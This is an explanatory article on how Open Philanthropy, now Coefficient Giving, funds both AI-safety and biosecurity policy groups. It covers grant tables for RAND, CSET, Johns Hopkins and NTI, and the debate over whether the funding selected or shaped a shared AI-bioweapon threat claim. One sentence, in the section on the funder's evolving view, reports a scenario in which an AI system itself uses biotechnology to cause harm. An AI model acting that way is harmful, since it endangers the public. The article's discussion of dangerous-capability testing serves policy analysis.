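# Shared philanthropic funding of AI-safety and biosecurity policy organizations

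## The funder, the two fields and the threat claim they share

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a philanthropic funder and advisor in San Francisco. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former journalist. Since 2015 it has become a leading supporter of organizations working on the safety and governance of artificial intelligence and on biosecurity, which covers pandemics, bioterrorism and biological research that could do great harm. Some organizations have taken its money for both, and a number of its grantees argue that AI could help someone cause a biological catastrophe and that governments should regulate AI partly for that reason. People disagree about whether the shared funding has anything to do with the shared argument.

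### Origins and money

Moskovitz and Tuna created their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011, according to Coefficient Giving's biography *Cari Tuna*. They hired no staff for it. Tuna said in an interview for Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that they instead started a project with GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches charities and recommends a few of them to donors. The project, first called GiveWell Labs, became Open Philanthropy in 2014 and separated from GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017).

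For most of the following years the organization worked as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", in the words of Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). The new name was meant to show that it now advises other donors too, which it does, but roughly four-fifths of the money it directed in 2025 still came from the founding couple. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, reported in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organization directed over $1 billion that year, including a little over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Tuna also chairs the boards of the two entities that employ most of the staff, and Moskovitz sits on both, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*.

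The organization has close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can per dollar or hour. The movement draws on utilitarian ideas, including those of the philosopher Peter Singer. Part of it prioritizes risks of global catastrophe because its members believe that future generations count and that very few people work to protect them. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy paid for the movement's events and organizations, and that the movement adopted the funder's method for choosing causes. Tuna told the same interviewer that most of the funder's partners are not part of the movement. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith observed that the tie put the organization years ahead on AI safety but also made it a target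 for people in the industry who think the fears are overstated.

### Why one funder entered both fields

The two fields have little in common as sciences. They came together at Open Philanthropy because its staff classed both as "global catastrophic risks". *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (Berger, 2014) defined these as risks bad enough to change humanity's very long-term course for the worse. The funder compares causes on three criteria: importance (how many people or animals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much additional funding could achieve). Berger thought that catastrophic risks did well on the first two and rather badly on the third, since humanity has little practice with such events and a donor would struggle to know whether a grant had made any difference.

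Within the category, Berger ranked human-made dangers above natural ones, partly because humans have survived natural risks for several hundred thousand years. If the chance of extinction had been 10% in every 10,000 years, the species would have had only about a 4% chance (0.9 to the power of 30) of surviving 30 such periods. The natural background risk is therefore probably low, though Berger conceded that this kind of inference is suspect because only survivors can make it. Humans have no comparable record of surviving technologies that are a few decades old or do not yet exist. This is a reason to rank biotechnology and AI above asteroids and volcanoes, whether or not the two technologies are connected.

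Berger's leading contenders were biosecurity, research on geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) and, with less confidence, AI. The US government had spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012, but Berger knew of only one American foundation active in the area, at a fairly low level. On AI, Berger was inclined to defer to the majority of AI researchers, who did not regard powerful autonomous systems as a substantial risk, and guessed that any funding would be smaller than for the other two causes. Holden Karnofsky, who then led the work, disagreed, adding a note to the same post that he found the cause considerably more promising. In early 2015 Open Philanthropy put biosecurity first on its list and called it the most threatening risk there, "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence."

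Karnofsky's view prevailed, and in 2016 he announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a major priority that year. He estimated at least a 10% chance that "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. His main reservation had been tractability, but he pointed to technical problems that researchers could already study and to philanthropy's record of slowly building up new fields. Berger had guessed wrong about the relative size of the two budgets. By November 2025 the funder had given more than $580 million to AI safety, according to the Chronicle, while Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists about $260 million for biosecurity.

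A donor who follows the neglectedness criterion looks for fields with almost no private money, and by spending heavily in them becomes a dominant private donor there. Any accurate account of who pays for biosecurity and AI policy will therefore show this funder at the center of both fields, but it would look much the same if the funder had never tried to connect them.

### How a grant is made

According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a grant usually starts with one employee, the investigator, who finds a promising organization, has a first conversation with it and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree, the investigator begins a full investigation, which takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the organization's time. The investigator then presents a detailed case for the grant to managers and leadership, who generally decide within two weeks. Occasionally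 they want substantial changes, such as a narrower focus or money for an extra hire, and the investigator takes these back to the organization.

The company that employs most of the funder's staff generally does not pay grants itself. It sends a formal recommendation to another entity, which may be Good Ventures, the funder's own public charity, or an outside charity such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. That entity does the legal checks and pays the grant. Over 99.5% of the grants that reached this stage have gone through, and most of the exceptions were at the grantee's request. So in practice the funder's staff make the decision, even when another entity pays. After a grant is made, its investigator typically asks for an update about every six months, and a grantee that wants a renewal goes through another investigation.

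Open Philanthropy has given program officers some freedom to depart from their superiors' views. Under an earlier rule, Karnofsky and Tuna had to be able to easily imagine supporting at least 90% of an officer's grants if they knew more. The remaining 10% needed only basic checks.

Open Philanthropy also published a page for many grants with the amount, date and reasoning. The fullest pages are candid, and *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) includes a section on what might go wrong. The center's staff reviewed that page before publication, so its wording was to some degree negotiated. Open Philanthropy has since become less open. It once published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, a practice it says "didn't scale well", and since its 2025 relaunch, featured grants listed by each fund have replaced the central database. Readers can therefore reconstruct the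 reasoning behind a 2017 grant much better than that behind a recent one.

Four kinds of money appear in the record, and people who argue about the funder's influence often run them together.

- *General support* is money that a recipient may spend on any of its work. The 2017 Johns Hopkins grant was mostly of this kind, although its title names three subjects.
- A *project grant* pays for a named piece of work. The public grant list of Open Philanthropy has both kinds for SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit: one grant for general support and others for its work on detecting pathogens early.
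- A *discretionary gift* is money for an organization's head to allocate, as with Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND. The funder uses the same adjective for something else, the small grants that its own senior staff can recommend without the standard approval.
- A *donor-advised fund* is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor recommends grants from it, the charity pays them, and the public often sees only the charity's name.

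General support is the hardest of these to interpret. If a center publishes a paper on AI and pathogens while an unrestricted grant covers part of its salaries, nobody can show whether the donor paid for that paper.

### Four grantees

Four recipients come up repeatedly. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a think tank founded in 1998, studies epidemics and biological attacks and is known for exercises in which former officials play out a crisis. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which the media owner Ted Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn founded in Washington in 2001, works on nuclear and biological dangers. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023), a paper on how to keep states from wanting biological weapons, is a fair example of its biological work. Jaime Yassif was previously the Open Philanthropy program officer on the Johns Hopkins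 grant.

RAND is a much larger and older research organization that does much of its work for the US government, especially the military. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened in 2019, advises policymakers on AI and other new technologies. CSET worked on AI from the start, whereas Johns Hopkins and NTI came to it from biology.

### The claim in its two forms

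Jonas Sandbrink, an Oxford researcher whose doctoral work Open Philanthropy funded, gave the clearest early statement of the AI-bio threat narrative. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) distinguished two kinds of software that public debate tends to mix up.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, might lower the barrier to making biological weapons. They can gather scattered knowledge, explain it to a beginner and point out what the beginner did not know to ask. Sandbrink's main historical case was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried and failed to make such weapons in the 1990s. On one account, its chief biologist did not grasp the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces, which a chatbot could have explained. Sandbrink acknowledged that the cult had other troubles as well. Much laboratory skill is also "tacit", meaning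 that people learn it by doing and seldom write it down. Sandbrink expected AI to help with undocumented tricks that an expert could put into words, but much less with manual skill.

Biological design tools might *raise the ceiling*. These are programs trained on biological data that help scientists design proteins and, perhaps one day, whole organisms. Using them takes expertise, so they would mostly help skilled groups and states. Sandbrink worried that such users could eventually make pathogens worse than any that have evolved, or weapons predictable enough for an army to want them. Companies that check orders for synthetic DNA against lists of dangerous sequences could also miss designs that resemble nothing known. In 2023 the tools could design only proteins with single, fairly simple functions.

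The two forms need different evidence. An experiment showing that novices with a chatbot do no better than novices with a search engine is relevant to the first form but hardly to the second. The forms also call for somewhat different rules, since a few large companies make the leading chatbots, whereas academic laboratories often release design tools for anyone to download. Sandbrink proposed independent testing of models before release, more care about open release, and mandatory screening of DNA orders. The two forms could merge if chatbots made design tools easy to operate, which would let more people cause the greater harm that these tools may make possible.

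Sandbrink called these risks "still largely speculative" and wanted studies of uplift, meaning how much better people do with an AI model than with ordinary sources. In the best-known demonstration at the time, students without scientific training spent one hour questioning chatbots about pandemic pathogens. The exercise had no comparison group using the web, so it could not measure uplift.

The funder has grown steadily more specific about how AI could add to biological threats. In 2014 Berger's examples of danger from AI were unemployment, accidents, crime and autonomous agents, and he listed biology separately. In 2016 Karnofsky feared that AI might speed up some "enormously powerful" technology that terrorists or authoritarians could use, without specifying which, and warned against letting such scenarios dominate. By 2025 Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*,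 listed bioweapon design first among their examples of extreme misuse. The next year Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for biosecurity invited work on AI models that assist experts as well as novices, and its post announcing the call added a newer scenario, in which the AI system itself uses biotechnology to cause harm.

### Selection or influence

Grantees may share this claim because the funder looked for organizations that already agreed with it (*selection*) or because its money changed what they worked on or said (*influence*). Both produce grantees who agree with their donor, so the agreement alone cannot distinguish them. Researchers could distinguish them by comparing what an organization believed before its first grant with what it took up afterwards, and by checking whether comparable experts without the money reached the same view.

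The 2017 Johns Hopkins page contains evidence of both selection and influence. The center had studied biological attacks for almost two decades before the grant, and Open Philanthropy chose it partly because its mission was "well aligned" with the funder's goals. But the center gave catastrophic risks a lower priority than the funder did. It was open to "ongoing input" and planned to devote about a third of its funding and staff time to such risks during the grant, and Open Philanthropy expected to help decide which projects came first. This is hard to describe as anything but influence, at least over the choice of topics, though it concerned pandemics, not AI. Open Philanthropy also expected the grant to make the center more independent, because the center had been relying on government contracts that limited what it could say and do.

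Berger and Oehlsen point to two papers from groups that Open Philanthropy had funded. One found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens. The other, from RAND, found that the models of the time did not substantially raise the risk of an attack. This disagreement is evidence against the theory that the donor pays for a particular conclusion. It is weaker evidence against the theory that funding influences which questions groups study, since both groups worked on the same one.

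## What the main grantees received for biosecurity and for AI policy

Open Philanthropy usually funded an organization for either biosecurity or AI. Of the four main grantees, only RAND is known to have received grants for both. Johns Hopkins and NTI received money for biosecurity, and CSET received it mainly for work on AI and security.

| Grantee | Biosecurity | AI |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | $14.0 million | $42.0 million |
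| CSET | — | $93.9 million |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $48.5 million | — |
| NTI | $29.5 million | — |
| SecureBio | $8.0 million | — |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | $7.6 million | — |
| Council on Strategic Risks | $6.7 million | — |
| Global Shield | Same grant also listed here | $2.3 million |
| Center for a New American Security | — | Several grants, amounts unknown |

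The totals cover 2017 to 2025 and are minimums. They leave out a grant to Johns Hopkins in October 2016 and one to CSET in January 2021, and later grants may also be missing because the funder retired its central database. A dash means no known grant in that field.

Most of the smaller recipients also work in only one field, either biosecurity or AI policy. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists three grants to SecureBio and two to the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington security institute that spends the money on biosecurity fellowships, policy work and running costs. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel of former officials that advises the government on biological threats, received $2.97 million in February 2020, according to Open Philanthropy's *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense*, and another $4.6 million in 2025. In AI policy, Politico reported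 in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) that the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, had received several grants to study the dangers of advanced AI. One, in 2020, was specifically for the researcher Paul Scharre.

Global Shield is harder to classify because it lobbies governments to prepare for global catastrophes in general. Open Philanthropy labeled its $2.32 million grant to the group "AI" but also included it in the biosecurity list, so the grant probably carried both labels. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on both AI and biological risk, received $5.1 million in general support under the biosecurity label alone. It could spend that money on either subject, so the label doesn't reliably show what the grant paid for.

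### Johns Hopkins and NTI

All the grants in the next table fall under biosecurity. The figures come from Open Philanthropy's grant pages and from the versions kept by Good Ventures, the foundation that pays the grants. Both have a page titled *Nuclear Threat Initiative*, for example.

| Grantee | Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins | Jan. 2017 | $16,000,000 | General support, health security, catastrophic pandemic risks | Open Philanthropy |
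| Johns Hopkins | Sept. 2019 | $20,192,755 | Biosecurity, catastrophic risks from pathogens, a program for emerging leaders | Open Philanthropy |
| Johns Hopkins | After Sept. 2019 | $1,860,000 | Master's and PhD training | Open Philanthropy |
| Johns Hopkins | 2023 | $10,000,000 | Biosecurity, catastrophic pandemic risks | Open Philanthropy |
| Johns Hopkins | 2024 and undated | $468,201 | Health Security Scholars (two grants) | Open Philanthropy |
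| NTI | Feb. 2017 | $476,859 | Planning the Global Health Security Index | Open Philanthropy |
| NTI | Oct. 2017 | $6,000,000 | Biosecurity program | Open Philanthropy |
| NTI | July 2018 | $3,556,773 | Producing the index | Good Ventures |
| NTI | Nov. 2018 | $1,904,942 | Biological Weapons Convention, international dialogues | Good Ventures |
| NTI | Feb. 2020 | $8,000,000 | Biosecurity program | Open Philanthropy |
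| NTI | May 2020 | $500,000 | Biosecurity program | Open Philanthropy |
| NTI | Dec. 2021 | $1,250,000 | Catastrophic biological risks | Open Philanthropy |
| NTI | 2023 | $7,831,500 | Gene synthesis safeguards, rules against biological weapons, building the field | Open Philanthropy |

The 2017 grant to the Johns Hopkins center was Open Philanthropy's largest in biosecurity up to then, and none of the published reasons for it concerned AI. Open Philanthropy thought that very few people in biosecurity were working explicitly on global catastrophic risks, and that the field had little policy research or advocacy independent of government. It regarded the center as the leading American think tank on the subject. That judgment depended heavily on Yassif, the program officer, who had talked to the center's leaders, read material they supplied and asked other experts about its work. Open Philanthropy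 did not review the center's publications exhaustively.

The funder singled out work on deliberate attacks and dangerous pathogens for praise. This work included Atlantic Storm, a 2005 exercise in which former senior officials played heads of state during a smallpox attack, and a 2015 paper by Tom Inglesby and David Relman on bioterrorism and pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It also included a survey in which experts disagreed considerably about how likely a bioterrorist attack was.

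Open Philanthropy was less sure about the center's effect on policy. It thought the record was strong in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters had made the government attentive, and less clear since. It blamed the government contracts, tight funding and fading official interest. The budget was meant to fix some of these problems. Of roughly $5.3 million a year, about $1.5 million would free staff from projects they considered less important, and another $1.3 million would partly replace unrestricted money the center had lost when it left UPMC, the medical center that had housed it. The rest would pay for new staff, including a communications director, and direct project costs.

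A little over half of the money replaced income that the center already had or had just lost, which is why Open Philanthropy expected the center's annual budget to grow by only about $2.7 million, from $5.3 million to $8 million. Open Philanthropy had also warned that some work on catastrophic risks might be controversial.

In January 2017 the release of ChatGPT was almost six years away, so Open Philanthropy cannot have chosen the center for its opinion of chatbots. But people who had long taken biological attack seriously would find it easier to believe that AI could make one more likely. Open Philanthropy's reasons for choosing the center in 2017 don't show whether it would have taken up AI without this donor.

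The later grants are evidence against only the crudest version of the influence theory, in which the donor paid more once it wanted the AI argument made. Spread over their three-year terms, the main Johns Hopkins grants came to $5.3 million a year from 2017, $6.7 million from 2019 and $3.3 million from 2023, when the argument was spreading. Core support for NTI's biosecurity program changed little, from $2 million a year from late 2017 to $2.7 million from 2020 and $2.6 million from 2023. These figures don't rule out influence, because a grantee whose support has just been halved may be more anxious to please than one whose support is growing.

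Some of the money linked grantees to each other. NTI worked with Johns Hopkins and the Economist Intelligence Unit to produce the Global Health Security Index, which compares how well at least 194 countries can prevent and handle epidemics. NTI modeled it on its own index for nuclear materials. By 2018, NTI and Johns Hopkins were therefore collaborating on a project with a common donor. According to NTI, Yassif moved there from the funder later that year to run the projects that the $1.9 million grant paid for.

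NTI's 2023 grant is more relevant to the AI debate than its label suggests, because one of its purposes was to safeguard gene synthesis, the commercial production of DNA to order. Sandbrink had proposed mandatory screening of such orders as a defense against misuse of AI, but biosecurity groups wanted it for their own reasons. A grantee can therefore support a policy that AI-safety groups also want without having changed its views.

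### CSET and RAND

The AI grants funded newer work, and much of the money went to organizations led by Jason Matheny, a former head of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. He was CSET's first director and, after working in the White House, became RAND's chief executive. The sources for these grants include Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation*, Good Ventures' *Georgetown University* and, for the most recent gift, Longterm Wiki's *RAND*, which copies an entry from the funder's database.

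| Grantee | Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Focus area | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Jan. 2019 | $55,000,000 | Launch of the center, over five years | AI and security | Good Ventures |
| CSET | Aug. 2021 | $38,920,000 | General support, over three years | AI and security | Good Ventures |
| RAND | Apr. 2023 | $5,500,000 | Technology policy training, research fund | AI | Good Ventures |
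| RAND | May 2023 | $14,000,000 | Biosecurity research and training | Biosecurity | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | Oct. 2023 | $10,500,000 | Training, research fund, graduate school, China research center | AI | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | Apr. 2024 | $2,500,000 | Training, research fund | AI | Good Ventures |
| RAND | July 2024 | $5,000,000 | Emerging technology initiatives | AI | Open Philanthropy |
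| RAND | Aug. 2024 | $6,000,000 | Technology and Security Policy Center | AI | Good Ventures |
| RAND | May 2025 | $2,500,000 | Training, research fund, graduate school, China research center | AI | Good Ventures |
| RAND | Sept. 2025 | $10,000,000 | Testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities, over three years | AI | Longterm Wiki |

CSET's launch grant and the eight gifts to RAND add up to $111 million for organizations that Matheny was running at the time. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the connection, explaining the April 2023 gift by saying that it had been impressed with his work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House. Matheny had discretion over most of the RAND money, so the funder's main decision was to choose him. This is a fairly clear case of selection, though the gifts could still have influenced the people working under him.

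For RAND, the table's focus-area labels are less informative than they look. Matheny used part of the October 2023 "AI" gift for the Pardee RAND Graduate School and a new center for the study of China. He spent the biosecurity gift on policy and technical research and on training people for the field. The focus area mainly shows which of the funder's teams recommended a gift. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads its biosecurity work, recommended the May 2023 gift, and Luke Muehlhauser or Trevor Levin, of the AI governance team, recommended most of the others. None of the published descriptions presents the two streams as a joint plan for AI and biology, but they show that two teams at the same funder backed the same chief executive within about a month.

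The September 2025 gift supports Canary, a project for testing whether AI systems have dangerous capabilities. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) had already announced about $38 million for Canary from another donor program, to be split between RAND and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. About $17 million of that was for METR. Tests for dangerous capabilities often include biological ones. If Canary's do, money categorized as AI funding pays for research on biological weapons.

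RAND is also the grantee for which the timing of the grants is most consistent with influence. It began receiving large gifts in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, just as officials started to ask how chatbots could help terrorists. But Matheny had taken over at RAND only the year before, and the funder had been backing his work since 2019, so his arrival would explain the gifts equally well.

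### Where the figures disagree

RAND received $5.5 million for AI in April 2023, $10 million for biosecurity in May and $10.5 million for AI in October. The three gifts come to $26 million, using Politico's figure for biosecurity. Two lower totals circulate, $15.5 million and $16 million, and each omits one gift. Politico reported the April and May gifts, which make up the $15.5 million. It published its article in the month of the third gift and could hardly have included it. In a letter to Matheny, Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), cited $16 million for work on AI, which is the sum of the April and October gifts without the biosecurity money.

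The grants total $30 million if the biosecurity gift is counted as $14 million, the figure Open Philanthropy was giving by May 2024. It may have added $4 million after Politico's report. It had also increased an earlier grant, made to Johns Hopkins in 2019, from $19.5 million, according to Good Ventures' *CHS*, to $19,862,755 by December 2021, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Health Security*. That figure later rose to $20,192,755. The funder also revised NTI's largest grant twice within a year of making it. Totals for the same grants can therefore differ depending on the year in which they were calculated.

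The same explanation cannot account for the differing figures for CSET's 2021 grant, because the funder's figure is the lower one. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives $38.92 million, while Politico and an article carried by CSET give $42 million. The larger sum may include part of the January 2021 grant. The gap is about 7 percent, too small to affect any argument about who supports CSET.

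### How much a grantee depends on the money

A grant matters more to a recipient with little other income. A rough measure of dependence is the grant's average annual value divided by the recipient's annual revenue. CSET's launch grant of $55 million over five years averaged $11 million a year.

For RAND, $11 million would be a small sum, equal to 2.8 percent of its 2021 revenue of $399.1 million, according to InfluenceWatch's *RAND Corporation*. Even if RAND had spent all $30 million of the 2023 gifts in a single year, they would have equaled about 7.5 percent of that revenue. In its accounts for September 2025, RAND (2026) listed $70.8 million in billed and unbilled costs still to be collected, more than the eight gifts' total of $56 million.

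RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center received $6 million in August 2024, which could be a large share of its budget. RAND's accounts cover the whole corporation, so the center's budget has to be guessed. If it were $20 million a year, the $6 million gift would cover 30 percent of one year and an $11 million gift 55 percent. At $300,000 a year per researcher, including overheads, $6 million would employ 20 researchers for a year. RAND as a whole would survive the loss of that money without much trouble, but the center might have to dismiss a good part of its staff, so RAND's overall finances are a poor guide to the position of the people there who write about AI.

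Open Philanthropy's $11 million a year was nearly all of CSET's funding in its first years. Politico wrote in 2023 that Open Philanthropy funded the center almost entirely, and the center's history supports this. According to CSET, the August 2021 grant was its third round of funding since 2019 and brought the total past $100 million. Open Philanthropy had made exactly three grants to it by then, in January 2019, January 2021 and August 2021, and the two with known amounts total $93.9 million. Other donors have since given much smaller amounts. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a twelve-month grant of $275,000 in October 2024, about 2 percent of the $13 million a year that the August 2021 grant provided.

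Johns Hopkins is in between, with a 2017 grant worth $5.3 million a year, or two-thirds of its center's expected $8 million budget. The grant probably made the center less dependent on government, as intended, but it also left one private donor supplying most of its income. Whether the center became more independent overall depends on how it would have acted in a disagreement with the donor over something the donor cared about, and the 2017 plan gives no example of one.

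The terms of a grant also affect how much pressure it puts on the recipient. CSET started with five years of funding, and the 2021 grant was meant to carry it through 2025. A center with funding for that long can displease its donor for quite a while before it needs to ask for more, though it does eventually have to ask. CSET described the enlarged 2021 agreement as a vote of confidence from its "main funder" in both its work and its "policy outcomes". Its staff therefore had good reason to think the donor cared how their research affected policy in Washington.

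The grantees deny that any of this affects their findings. RAND's spokesperson told Politico that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis, and CSET's said the center has complete discretion over its projects and recommendations. The Center for a New American Security replied that it takes no institutional positions and accepts money from a broad range of sources. These rules may well protect a given paper's conclusion, but they can have little effect on the earlier decision to create an AI policy center with a certain number of staff. In CSET's case, Open Philanthropy's money made that decision possible.

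### The scale in 2026

Coefficient Giving expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity in 2026. That is equal to nearly two-fifths of the roughly $260 million it lists for the program's whole history, and more than six times the grant Johns Hopkins received in 2017.

Anyone could apply for part of the money by submitting a proposal of up to 500 words by May 11, 2026. The call had four categories: ways to stop diseases from spreading, safeguards on technology, policy and advocacy, and building the field. Much of this work does not necessarily involve AI. For example, Coefficient Giving was interested in cheap air disinfection and stockpiles of reusable respirators for essential workers.

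The two fields now overlap within a single budget, in the category for technological safeguards. For grants on AI and biology, Coefficient Giving gave priority to safeguards that hold up against misuse and to tests of AI models that are credible enough to "unambiguously prompt action if they trigger". One example was what it called a "rule-in" evaluation, which tests whether a model can help experts with novel dangerous pathogens. If this works like a rule-in test in medicine, a positive result would be strong evidence of danger, but a negative one would be weak evidence of safety. Other suggestions were more neutral, such as measuring whether a lack of particular biological datasets really limits what AI models can do, or whether more computing power would make up for it.

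The advocacy category covered campaigns for enforceable gene synthesis screening and for laws requiring suppliers to check who their customers are, as well as policy frameworks for AI in biology. One grantee, Blueprint Biosecurity, has an arm with the tax status of an advocacy group, which Coefficient Giving had already supported.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave Johns Hopkins mostly unrestricted money and then discussed priorities with its staff. By 2026 any organization could read a list of AI projects that the funder hoped to support and write a proposal to match. The funder also accepted proposals for other projects but warned that they were less likely to be funded. This gave biosecurity groups with no particular interest in AI a financial reason to take an interest in it, even though every grant from the call for proposals would count as biosecurity money.

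## Other donors and how the totals are counted

Other donors have always shared Open Philanthropy's interest in both AI and biological risk. Several smaller ones fund both fields, or the area where they meet. If donors decide independently to fund the same work, one funder's preferences are less likely to explain that support, so it matters how independent these donors are.

### The smaller donors

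Of these donors, Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic fund that tries to eliminate pandemic risks, works closest to the overlap between AI safety and biosecurity. Its two priorities in 2025 were safeguards for AI models trained on biological data and safeguards for the commercial production of DNA. *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* (Tessa and Anemone, 2025), a newsletter for groups working on catastrophic biological risk, lists several of its projects but no funding amounts. Sentinel is working with CEPI, an international partnership that funds vaccine development, on "managed access", which lets legitimate scientists use a risky model without releasing it to everyone. It is extending a catalog of biological design tools with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and has mapped the companies that sell custom gene-length DNA. Epoch is also a large grantee of Coefficient Giving,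 which renewed its support with $68 million over three years, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. *Longtermist Funders*, an online survey of the field, puts the fund's giving at $141 million since 2019, most of it outside biology. In the fund's own grant process, several evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, software turns the estimates into a proposed allocation, and the donors make the final decision. In 2025 the fund made a grant to SecureDNA, which screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences, partly so that it could catch sequences designed by AI. A year earlier SecureDNA had listed Open Philanthropy as its only philanthropic collaborator. The two donors chose SecureDNA through separate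 processes, though the Survival and Flourishing Fund may well have taken Open Philanthropy's earlier support as a recommendation.

According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Tallinn and Moskovitz are both initial funders of Lightcone Commons, a fund announced in 2026 that uses Tallinn's method but plans to run four rounds a year.

Tallinn also helped found the Future of Life Institute in 2014, with the physicist Max Tegmark and three others. The institute makes grants and campaigns for stricter AI policy. Open Philanthropy has given it $1.9 million, but it has had many other donors and received about 1,500 donations in its first eight years. Its clearest project across the two fields is an 18-month partnership with the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) on how AI affects nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks. The account FAS published gives no sum. Its author, who had worked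 on nuclear nonproliferation, began the project thinking of existential risk mainly as nuclear risk and ended it thinking of AI as a "force multiplier" for several such risks. A project with an interested partner changed the author's mind, as the influence theory would predict, but the partner was not Open Philanthropy, and the author may simply have found the evidence convincing.

Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. It directed more than $50 million in 2025. Its AI grants have supported groups that test what AI systems can do, including whether those systems could speed up the misuse of biology. It also has a nuclear program.

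Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, is harder to treat as independent of the other donors. Andrew Snyder-Beattie of Open Philanthropy and Joshua Monrad, then at the foundation Effective Giving and later at Sentinel Bio, reviewed its guide to catastrophic biological risks. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on catastrophic biological risks* recommends SecureBio, which Open Philanthropy also funds, and IBBIS, a Geneva organization for DNA screening that grew out of NTI. Christian Ruhl, who had worked on these risks at Founders Pledge, joined Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team in 2025. Outside review is good practice, but when the reviewers work for the other main donors, the recommendations are likely to resemble those donors' own.

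The FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, would have changed this picture most. Its interests included both AI and biological risk. When the exchange collapsed in November 2022, the field lost a large source of planned money, which other donors only partly replaced. ChatGPT appeared the same month, so groups working on AI and biology had one fewer large donor just as the subject became political, and they presumably depended more on Open Philanthropy.

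On the available evidence, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute and Longview choose their own grants, while Founders Pledge has shared advice and a staff member with Open Philanthropy. Sentinel's decisions also look separate, though its people and grantees overlap with Open Philanthropy's. All these donors come from the same circle of people worried about global catastrophe, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with an outside funder, such as a medical foundation, would be.

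### A report with an unnamed donor

In October 2023 NTI published *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023), an early statement of the AI-bio threat narrative by an established security organization. The report acknowledges one funder, Fidelity Charitable. Because Fidelity Charitable sponsors donor-advised funds, the acknowledgment does not identify who chose to spend the money on this subject.

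Almost anyone with an account could have been the donor. Open Philanthropy is one possibility, because it had funded NTI's biosecurity program since 2017 and had once employed Jaime Yassif, one of the report's five authors. But it had publicly announced its grants to NTI and had no obvious reason to hide this one, so an unrelated donor seems at least as likely.

The acknowledgment may also leave out some of the support. Three of the five authors were NTI staff or consultants. NTI's biology programs cost about $4.8 million a year around that time, and Open Philanthropy's core grants, at about $2.6 million a year, equaled a little over half of that. Even if somebody else paid for the report through Fidelity Charitable, Open Philanthropy's money probably helped maintain the team that wrote it. Neither kind of funding shows that a donor influenced the text. Counting only named grants would miss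 whoever gave through Fidelity Charitable, while counting only the acknowledgment would miss Open Philanthropy's core support.

### Rival totals

Published totals for this network of donors range from about $1 billion to more than $43 billion, mostly because their compilers counted different things.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher of technology culture and a critic of the AI-safety movement, has tracked its funding for years. In November 2025, Fortune reported her estimate that a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing "existential risk" from AI. In her October 2026 map, the total was about $2.9 billion, roughly 71% of it from Coefficient Giving.

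That share comes to about $2.06 billion, which is plausible only if the map includes a lot of very recent money. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building the field, and said it was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. So perhaps half of its part of the map dates from 2026. Much of that is for work that grantees have yet to do, such as $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization. This recent growth in funding cannot explain what anyone said about AI and biological weapons in 2023.

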